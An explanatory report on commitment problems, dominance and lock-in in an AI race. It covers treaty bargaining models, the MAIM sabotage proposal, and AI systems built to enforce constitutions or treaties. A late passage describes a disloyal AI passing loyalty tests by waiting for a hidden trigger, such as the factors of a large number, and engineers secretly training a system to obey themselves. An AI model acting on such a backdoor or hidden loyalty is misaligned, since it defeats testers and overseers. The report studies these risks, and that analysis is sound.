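# Binding commitments by a dominant AI power and among AI rivals

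## The question and the terms it turns on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give a few states or companies far more economic and military power than anyone holds today. Some of them might then make promises or set rules that later generations cannot undo. People who write about this usually picture either rivals of roughly equal strength who bind one another by agreement, or a single winner whom nobody can resist.

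Suppose the United States and China are developing very capable AI at about the same pace. Neither trusts the other, and each fears that a short lead could be decisive, so they sign a treaty. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 account of a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes how this might go. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's inspectors can audit. AI development continues under a limit that both countries raise together. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AI systems share human aims, they give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons. The American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday policy, but the AI systems would block anyone who staged a coup and ordered a launch.

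Now suppose that one country pulls so far ahead that it can disable every other country's armed forces, including nuclear arsenals, and suffer little in return. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how an AI race might end, includes a story in which a secret project gives a country this power and its leaders shape the rest of history. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that the winner could shut down all other AI programmes by threat or by force. It could then write a constitution without the agreement of anyone outside the country. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains how such a constitution could last. The winner would train an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution, make its military and police robots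 obey that system, store copies in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check that newer systems have not drifted from it.

A world shaped by a treaty among rivals and a world shaped by one dominant power might be equally hard to change a century later, but only the treaty is plainly a case of commitment. Do only near-equal rivals need binding commitments, or does a single leader also have reasons to bind itself and the means to bind others? The answer depends a good deal on how one defines commitment, dominance and lock-in, and writers do not all use these words in the same way.

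### Commitment and dominance

A *commitment* is a pledge to act, or not to act, in a certain way. For example, a government makes one when it promises never to use AI to destroy another country's nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest (2026) use almost this definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, their study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries.

A commitment is *credible* if others have good reason to believe that its maker will keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice. The government gives up nothing by keeping its promise about the deterrent while it has no weapon that could defeat the deterrent, so the promise is credible only if rivals can expect it to hold once such a weapon works. Game theorists call a promise credible only if keeping it would be rational for its maker at that point. Patell and Guest allow that, in practice, adversaries may believe a promise that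 fails this test.

A commitment is *binding* if its maker cannot break it, or would lose more than it gained by breaking it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of two nations that verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty.

A commitment can be credible without being binding, and the reverse is also possible. Rivals may believe a country with a long record of restraint even though nothing would stop it from changing course. A machine that retaliates automatically binds its builder even if the builder keeps it secret, but then it deters nobody. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises a similar worry about treaties. Each side could build a system that punishes its own cheating, but the other side might still struggle to verify what that system does. (AGI, artificial general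 intelligence, is AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) Economists and political scientists use the term *commitment problem* for cases where a deal that all sides prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and nothing would stop it. Two countries have a commitment problem if both would rather slow down but they race because each expects the other to cheat.

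A *dominant power* is a state, company or coalition that no other actor or group of actors could stop or punish. A country whose defences had made every foreign arsenal useless might qualify. The United States today does not, because Russia could devastate it.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is more demanding. It is a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. The country with the perfect defences would hold one if it could also prevent anybody from ever building an arsenal that got through them. Keeping the position matters because a power might be dominant for ten years and then lose its lead. Patell and Guest adopt a definition on which the holder can sustain its position indefinitely, but they also point out that adversaries might expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary, which is hard to reconcile with that definition.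 It is simpler to use dominance for an actor's strength at one moment, and decisive strategic advantage for dominance that the actor can keep.

In a *multipolar world*, several powers can each do the others serious harm and none is dominant. Today's world, with its several nuclear-armed states, is an example. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies the term to a story in which one country wins a decisive advantage and its government then gives up its power and grants all humans a roughly equal say in the future. This report instead treats that story as an example of what a dominant power might choose to do.

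### Lock-in and revision

Researchers in this field most often start from the definition of *lock-in* in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. More than one outcome may still be possible. The paper's simplest example is human extinction. Another is the moment when many independent groups have sent colonising expeditions into space in different directions, so that nobody can ever again coordinate them all.

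The probabilities here are those an imagined observer would assign, not any particular person's guesses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only truly unpredictable things, such as the weather, as chance.

They contrast their definition with one from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's wording doesn't specify for whom change must be almost impossible. Suppose a society hands its government to AI systems that its founders built to dislike certain reforms. Those systems have the power to carry out the reforms but never will. It is unclear whether this counts as lock-in under Ord's definition, but it clearly does under a definition based on probability.

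MacAskill reaches the same view by considering human rulers. If "lock-in" required that there be no exit, it would exclude people who hold power, shape society as they like and go on doing so indefinitely. These people could change their views and alter everything, but they won't, and MacAskill regards this as one of the central cases the term should cover. This matters for dominant powers because it means a ruler can lock in the future without promising anything to anyone.

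The definition has weaknesses, some of which its proponents concede. It does not distinguish a hasty decision to freeze one person's idea of a good society from the settled opinion of people who have reflected for centuries and remain open to argument. It also sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty, so it draws no clear line between lock-in and ordinary influence on the future. And a locked-in world can still change. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes out on top after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the years, but which country won could still determine much of the eventual outcome.

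*Revision* is a later change to an arrangement, whether by agreement, by one party's decision or by breakdown. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down in this sense, with a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. Some revision is compatible with lock-in. A constitution might always let citizens vote on taxes but permanently deny them control of the army.

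### One agency at the top

A single authority could end up in charge of the world through conquest, the obvious route, or by other means. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices because it enforces only a few background rules.

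Bostrom gives an example of how agreement might produce a singleton without conquest. In it, a moral code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor and punish violations, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it amounts to a singleton.

A treaty could work in a similar way. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers an impartial military that the United States and China build together. AI systems bound to enforce the two countries' deal would control it, and it would be strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. An ordinary arms control treaty leaves both governments independent, with no authority above them. If the joint force could overrule both governments and neither could dissolve it, it would be the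 highest authority. Whether it was a full singleton would depend on how much else it controlled. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise see two routes to global government. One country or coalition may become much stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers may agree to stronger institutions to manage very fast technological change.

The conqueror could be a private project as well as a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the idea that the first project to build AGI could grow into a world government. It warns that a private project would by default be controlled by its chief executive or by corporate governance rules that nobody designed for political power.

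Bostrom thought a singleton formed in advance might distribute benefits more equally than one formed by whoever won. But both could be permanent, and a bad government in either would have no competitors to overtake it or serve as a model for reform. The number of parties who signed at the start therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much freedom anyone will have later.

### Binding oneself, binding others, binding each other

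Much confusion in this area comes from using "commitment" for three different acts.

*Self-binding* means deliberately removing or penalising one's own future options. For example, a state might build AI systems that will retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also hurts the state itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the things that advanced AI could make possible. This commitment is a threat, so not all commitments are friendly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, and they expect this to help coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation.

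The victorious country binds others when it imposes its constitution on them. The people under that constitution have pledged nothing, so they have made no commitment as defined above, although the victor may extract pledges from them and build machines that enforce those pledges.

Parties to a treaty bind each other. Each gives up some freedom on condition that the others do too. They may each bind themselves and inspect one another, or they may build a single enforcer together.

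When a state binds itself, including by treaty, it ends up binding others over a long enough period. The people who made the decision eventually leave office or die, and the people who then live under it had no part in making it.

### The argument that only rivals need commitments

There is a simple case for thinking that binding commitments belong to a multipolar world. It has four steps.

1. Commitments serve to win the cooperation, or calm the fear, of those who could hurt you.
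2. A dominant power has no one who could hurt it.
3. It could not bind itself anyway, since no one could enforce the promise.
4. So lock-in through commitment arises among rivals, and a dominant power locks things in simply by staying in power.

Most of what researchers have written about AI and war fits the idea that commitments are for dealing with dangerous people. Patell and Guest treat restraint as one option worth weighing for the United States, because frightened adversaries might otherwise start a preventive war, and they say explicitly that its purpose would be to benefit the United States. If those adversaries could not attack, restraint would no longer serve that purpose. The claim about enforcement has a long history, which includes Thomas Hobbes on sovereigns. The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a modern version in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, arguing that those who hold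 political power cannot bind their future actions because no outside agency can force them to comply.

According to steps 1 and 2, a dominant power has no motive to bind itself, and according to step 3, it has no means of doing so. Either claim would be enough to rule out self-binding, so anyone who thinks a dominant power might bind itself has to supply both a motive and a method. Such a power could still bind others, but someone who accepts the argument would call that ruling and use "commitment" only for promises.

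Every step of the argument has its critics. Some people want to bind themselves for reasons unrelated to retaliation, which counts against the claim about motive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention groups that would like the future not to stray too far from their ideals, such as libertarians who set up very long-lasting constraints against interference with individual freedom. Such a group fears its own successors. Timing also matters, because a country may make its promises while it is still gaining power and others can still stop it.

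A dominant power is by definition one that nobody can hurt, so the dispute is about whether anyone could become one. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or run a leak-proof missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have today's systems but not over rivals who are only slightly behind. If the doubters are right, the argument could be sound and still apply to nobody. *The three main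 doctrines on the future of AI* notes that the winner of a race might also be unable to keep its own country stable, and a government that no foreign army can harm may still have to reassure its generals or its engineers.

The most technical disagreement is probably over whether self-binding needs an outside enforcer. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. If the United States could no longer make such a threat, no outside enforcer would be needed. They admit, though, that credible restraint is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that only the United States will get these new capabilities, and that it may take both technical breakthroughs and a large policy effort.

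The conclusion also goes beyond what the earlier steps support. They give no reason to think that agreements among rivals will last, and the history of arms control gives some reason to doubt it. They also don't show that a dominant power can stay dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's best guess is that a dominant institution could do so until it met aliens or ran out of usable resources, because it could watch everyone else with few resources and stop them from building weapons or a competing power. But this institution would depend on AI systems that pursue fixed goals, much like MacAskill's machine-enforced constitution. "Simply staying in power" is a fair description if the rulers can still switch those systems off or rewrite them, but if they have given up that ability, a power with no rivals has made a binding commitment.

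## Why near-equal rivals need binding agreements

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so in principle they could always divide it in a way that leaves both better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. Part of his answer is that governments know more than their rivals do about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to bluff. The rest is the commitment problem, which can lead two governments to fight even when they agree exactly on who is stronger and understand each other's motives.

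### When one side is growing stronger

Suppose a country expects to become much stronger than its rival. It would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, since a believable promise could prevent a war. But no court can hold it to the promise, and once it is stronger it will gain by breaking it. The rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

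*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyzes a version of this model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of whatever is at stake. For example, suppose two countries share the income from a disputed region. Today each would have a 50% chance of winning a war over it, but next year new weapons will raise one country's chance to 90%. A war would permanently destroy 20% of the income, and the winner would take the rest.

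If the declining country attacks now, it has a 50% chance of getting 80% of the income, so it expects 40%. If it waits, the rising country will be able to expect 72% from a war (90% of 80%) and will accept nothing less in negotiations. That leaves the declining country with 28% at most. It does better to attack, even if the rising country offers it the whole of this year's income to hold off, provided that it cares enough about later years. (With these numbers, "enough" means valuing each year at more than about 83% of the year before.)

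A permanent even split would be better for both countries than a war today, since each would get 50% instead of an expected 40%. They can't have it because nobody would believe that the rising country would settle for 50% once it could get 72% by fighting.

More generally, if the rising country's chance of winning suddenly goes up by Δ and war destroys a fraction *d* of the stakes, a patient declining country attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. When *d* is 20%, any shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to an attack. When *d* is half or more, no shift is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points. If the shift in the example took ten years instead of happening suddenly, the rising country could hand over its share of the income for several years before it had the strength to demand more, and that might be enough to prevent the war.

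Fearon stresses that the declining country may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. AI fits the theory well because the shift in power might be large and fast. Many researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. A rival that starts six months behind might end up too far behind to catch up.

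Fearon mentions that a rising state can make its rival less fearful by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. The equivalent for AI might be to share advanced chips or cap their number, which would work only if the rising state could not easily take the chips back or lift the cap.

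### A bargain made before anyone knows who will win

In the example of the disputed region, both countries know which of them is rising. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might not know. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains how this uncertainty could make a bargain possible. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each, whoever gains the advantage.

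How much better the deal is than the race depends on how much each country values additional resources. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same amount. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as big an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units a value of 2, and 10,000 units a value of 4. The race gives each country an even chance of 1 unit or 10,000, which has an average value of 2. So each country should value the race the same as 100 units for certain, and the deal offers it 5,000.

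The same method shows how unequal the odds can be before the leader refuses an equal split. If a country's chance of winning is *p*, the race is worth 4*p* to it. Half the total, 5,000 units, is worth about 3.7, so the country accepts half as long as *p* is no more than about 92%. The same limit applies to the other country, so both accept an equal split when each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. "Near-equal" rivals therefore include a pair in which one country has a 90% chance of total victory.

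Beyond that range the terms have to favour the leader. The least that a country will accept is 10 to the power of 4*p*, which gives these figures:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the trailing side accepts | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 98% | 8,318 | 1.2 | 1,681 |
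| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

When the leader has a 98% chance of winning, it insists on at least 8,318 units. The trailing country would accept almost any share and could get up to about 1,680 units, or 17% of the total. That is about eight times the average value of its 2% chance of winning, which is roughly 200 units. The leader would give up that much because a 2% chance of losing nearly everything is very bad for a country with logarithmic utility. At 100%, the leader has no risk to insure against and so no reason to make a deal.

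The amount left to bargain over also tends to shrink over time. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will move them to 90% for one side or the other. Neither country can predict which side the news will favor, but both know it will cut the amount left to bargain over from 9,800 units to 6,016. Forethought's analysis implies that the trailing country in particular should want to sign early. A leader has some reason to hold out, though its rival can offer it better terms to sign now.

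All of this depends on aversion to risk. A risk-neutral country values 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000, so at even odds it is indifferent between the race and an equal split. At any other odds the leader would rather race than split equally, and an unequal split doesn't help. Whatever *p* is, the two countries' expected winnings add up to everything there is to divide, so no split can give both of them more. They gain only if the race itself is costly. If a war or a frantic arms race would destroy 1,000 of the winner's 10,000 units, each side expects about 4,500 at even odds and an equal split gives each about 500 more. That is the only kind of gain in the example of the disputed region, where peace is worth having because war destroys things. (A deal could also help risk-neutral countries if cooperation made the total larger, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely in some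 cases.)

Most people would much rather have a secure fortune than a coin flip between a vast one and poverty, and it would be odd if their governments felt very differently about national survival. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assume that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If the total is 10,000 units, the guaranteed share is 2,000, while a country with logarithmic utility would value the gamble at only about 6. But a government that wanted its ideology to prevail everywhere might care about the last thousand units as much as the first, and one that wanted supremacy for its own sake might regard an equal split as a defeat. The case for a deal with such a government is much weaker, and its rivals might not know that they were dealing with one.

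### Why the deal is hard to keep

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the incentive to share lasts only while neither country knows which will win. Once one country has superintelligence and its rival doesn't, the winner gives up half of everything by honouring the deal and gets nothing in return. Even with logarithmic utility, the winner prefers 10,000 units to 5,000.

Ordinary insurance has the same structure. After a fire, the insurer would rather not pay, but a court can force it to. Forethought notes that two great powers have no court above them, and that the usual penalties for breaking a treaty, such as sanctions and a bad reputation, hardly matter to a state that is about to become unbeatable. The countries therefore need to sign before they know who will win, and they need something that will restrain the winner afterwards. AI systems built to enforce the terms might do this,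 but they will be largely untested when the deal is most valuable.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar problem inside countries. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to do so, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions.

However, a deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. Suppose each country thinks the deal has only a 50% chance of holding, and that if it collapses they will be back in an even race. With logarithmic utility, signing is then worth as much as about 700 units for certain, seven times as much as the race alone. But the race might not be even after a collapse. A country that slowed its own programme because it trusted the deal could be behind by the time its rival cheated. If one side expects to be worse off after a collapse than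 it would have been without a deal, it may reasonably refuse to sign.

Governments may also have reason not to want such a deal, because they would be dividing up resources, perhaps including other stars, before they had any clear idea what they might do with them. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. The essay still favours deals between great powers, partly because a future with two systems seems safer than one in which a single autocrat decides everything. It suggests safeguards such as a cap on how much anyone can commit and a rule that cancels bargains that were clearly foolish when the parties made them.

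### Balanced growth and mutual sabotage

Two rivals might avoid needing a binding deal if neither ever gets far ahead. Under what Forethought calls iterative growth, both countries expand at about the same rate, and each punishes small violations by the other. If the United States builds more data centres than it should this year, China builds more next year or disables some of the American ones. Neither has to trust the other's promises about the distant future, because each has a reason to behave well now.

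The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if each side can see what the other is doing, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single violation can be decisive. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy with AI. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. How often they expect to meet doesn't matter, because a dead man can't retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem during the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles and neither could gain much by cheating a little. Inspectors and satellites can count missile sites fairly well, but Forethought worries that a country might accumulate the technologies for a decisive advantage in secret.

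Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a harsher form of balance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if a rival tried to turn a lead in AI into dominance, any great power would sabotage the rival's project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, states use nuclear deterrence to threaten punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop the project before it succeeds.

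In terms of Powell's model, sabotage is a substitute for preventive war that can halt the shift in power while destroying very little. A country that would never start a nuclear war to stop a rival's AI programme might therefore be quite willing to wreck some of the rival's computers. The damage stays small only if the victim doesn't respond with something worse.

For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project, have time to act against it and be able to damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. They propose that governments treat fully autonomous AI research as a line no one may cross, agree on a set of escalating responses, and avoid protecting their projects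 so heavily that rivals take it as a sign of aggression.

Critics have attacked each of these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan requires, which could make the arrangement unstable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the step from autonomous AI research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they regard as dangerously unstable.

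Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country that tried anyway, since that country would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes MAIM depend less on deterrence and more on sabotage working, perhaps many times. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt the parallel with nuclear weapons for related reasons, including that it is hard to know who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think this matters little, because a project that might mysteriously fail is a bad investment whoever is responsible.

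Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM in general by arguing that bad intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and panicky attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That seems right, but it also means MAIM doesn't remove the need for an agreement. They describe MAIM as a way to get through some years until states can move to something easier to verify, and they hope the threat of sabotage will push reluctant governments into accepting inspections.

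Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommend nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, on the model of measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If attacks on AI programmes achieve little, governments have less reason to launch them in a crisis. But a country that is falling behind also loses its easiest way of stopping the leader. Whether resilience is worth that loss depends on how much the leader could do with its lead.

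### Whether anyone could win outright

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let any country conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, or coerce it on vital matters. The country would have to destroy all the rival's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

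A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and even a superintelligent planner would struggle to estimate the chance of success. The defender could make a strike harder with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. Fearon thinks perfect defence looks no easier, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. A country that feared a missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or hide them near its ports. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

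Economic growth wouldn't be decisive either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

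If he is right, preventive war becomes less likely under his own earlier theory, because the shift in power is smaller and a war would destroy far more than half of what is at stake. A nuclear deterrent also changes the bargain over future resources. Suppose it guarantees the loser of the race 1,000 units instead of 1, and leaves the winner with 9,000. At even odds, the race is then worth 3,000 units to each country instead of 100, and both accept an equal split only if each country's chance of winning is between about 27% and 73%. The deterrent therefore makes the deal less valuable but easier to enforce, because a country that still has its weapons can punish cheating.

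Governments might not accept Fearon's argument, though, and they will act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that a state might strike because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent, even if the rival could never do so. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to expect restraint, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI systems were improving explosively.

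They are less willing than Fearon to set limits on what a superintelligence could do, and compare humans who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon replies to this sort of argument that if we may imagine any ability at all, we no longer have a sensible way to choose a policy. He concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders.

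Fearon's case is strongest where the prize is territory or control of a government, but much of what Forethought's 10,000 units represent is neither. A country with a large lead in AI and robotics might claim most of the usable resources in space without invading anyone. Its rival could threaten nuclear war in response, but the threat would be hard to believe if the rival's cities and borders were safe. A reliable deterrent might therefore protect a country from conquest but still leave it with a very small share of the future, unless it had secured a larger share by agreement while the race was close.

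## How AI systems could enforce a commitment

A deal between rivals needs a way to hold the winner to its terms. Some researchers think engineers might one day build an AI system that enforces an agreement even against the wishes of the government that paid for it. A dominant power could use the same methods to protect its own constitution.

### Building an AI to guard a text

Written constitutions leave gaps, and after the founders die nobody can ask them what they meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the founders' goals in an AI system instead. Founders who wanted to ban weapons of mass destruction, for example, could spend years discussing borderline cases with the system until it reliably gave the answers they would give. It could then judge weapons that nobody had yet imagined. The system would only need to be about as capable as a person.

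Enforcing the commitment would also require force. MacAskill suggests that if the central AI system doesn't run the country itself, military and police robots loyal to it could watch for people building disloyal robots and refer disputed cases to it. Many past regimes fell because their own soldiers or security services turned on them or stood aside, and a regime with loyal robots wouldn't have this problem.

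Copies protect the system against accidents. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of changing accidentally. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of misreading the digit falls to about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is less than one in two billion. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The duplication needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much duplication per step as one with a million. These figures hold only if errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

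An AI system could still change its goals as it learns. Error correction ensures that a machine runs its program faithfully, but running that program might gradually change how the machine interprets the constitution.

The proposed remedy is to keep the original version of the AI system in storage and start a fresh copy for important decisions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon and question the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. But a system from 2045 that has to rule on a machine invented in 2145 must first be told what the machine does, and the choice of facts might sway its ruling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest starting several copies, briefing each one differently and comparing their answers. If the answers depended on the briefing, the institution could pick a safe but mediocre option and avoid the question in future. An institution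 that was very concerned about drift could even forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress altogether.

Copies that learn on the job would do the everyday work. They would be reset often and supervised by less experienced copies. Testers would also put the systems through simulated crises, including some that offered a chance to betray the institution. A disloyal system might still pass if it was waiting for a signal that the testers couldn't produce. For example, it might behave well until it saw the prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The testers could guard against this by learning to read the system's internal computations, or by having a supervisor step in whenever something unprecedented appeared.

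Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that an institution could preserve the information, and that an institution which already dominated the world could stop others from disrupting it. They are less sure that people can give an AI system the goals they intend and that those goals will then stay the same. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift. Among outside threats, they worry most about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with several.

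### What changes when there are two powers

A dominant power that builds such a system has to satisfy only itself, not a foreign government. It can inspect every computer and robot because it owns them or can send troops wherever they are. Its leaders might still worry that the engineers had secretly trained the system to obey the engineers themselves.

Dominance also makes the less certain steps easier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this kind of alignment is probably achievable, partly because a dominant institution could ban competing AI systems. It could then use slow, inefficient systems that it understood very well, and stop them from learning if learning caused drift. Two rivals can do these things only if they both agree to, and then they have another agreement to enforce. The confident claim about preventing disruption also holds for rivals only if they act together. It would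 apply to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers had jointly set up and armed.

According to MacAskill, two countries that wanted an AI-enforced treaty would need everything a single hegemon needs, plus a verifiable agreement that all military and police AI systems in both countries are loyal to the treaty. He thinks this could be possible in principle with better interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing.

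Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American base and examine the AI system that controls its drones. With good enough interpretability tools, they might become confident that this system would refuse to break the treaty. They would still need to know that the drones will be running the same system next week and that there isn't a hidden base. These tools can't find hidden systems, so the inspectors would also have to track chips, electricity and factories. Even the enormous search in the *Plan A* scenario leaves a small share of AI chips missing. Whether that matters depends on what a small hidden force could do to a large visible one.

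In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was unsure whether treaties between powers with advanced AI would be easier to verify. Inspectors would have better instruments, but parties would also have better ways to hide things. More of the activity a treaty might regulate would take place inside computers, out of reach of physical surveillance.

### Designs for rivals

In the simplest design, each country is in charge of its own enforcer. Forethought describes two versions. In one, a country installs an AI system that will retaliate if the other side cheats, even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. This resembles the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles with very little human involvement, but an AI system could answer a small violation with a small response. In the other, a country installs a system that will damage the country itself if its own government cheats.

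The less likely a punishment device is to work, the more damage it must threaten to deter cheating. In Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units of resources, a winner that honours an equal split keeps 5,000. A device that is certain to work must therefore leave a cheating winner with less than 5,000. If the device has a 50% chance of working, a country with logarithmic utility will cheat unless the punishment would leave it with less than 2,500. The threshold falls to about 310 at 20% and about 10 at 10%. (The formula is 10,000 × (1/2)^(1/*q*), where *q* is the chance that the punishment happens.) A device that the government could probably disable would therefore have to threaten near-total ruin. Few governments would install a machine that might ruin them by mistake.

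The greatest threat to such a device is its own government, which controls the building, can cut off the power and can feed the device false reports. Foreign hackers might also fool it into punishing a country that had kept its word. The two governments could agree to inspect each other's devices, but each would face the same difficulty as the inspectors at the drone base.

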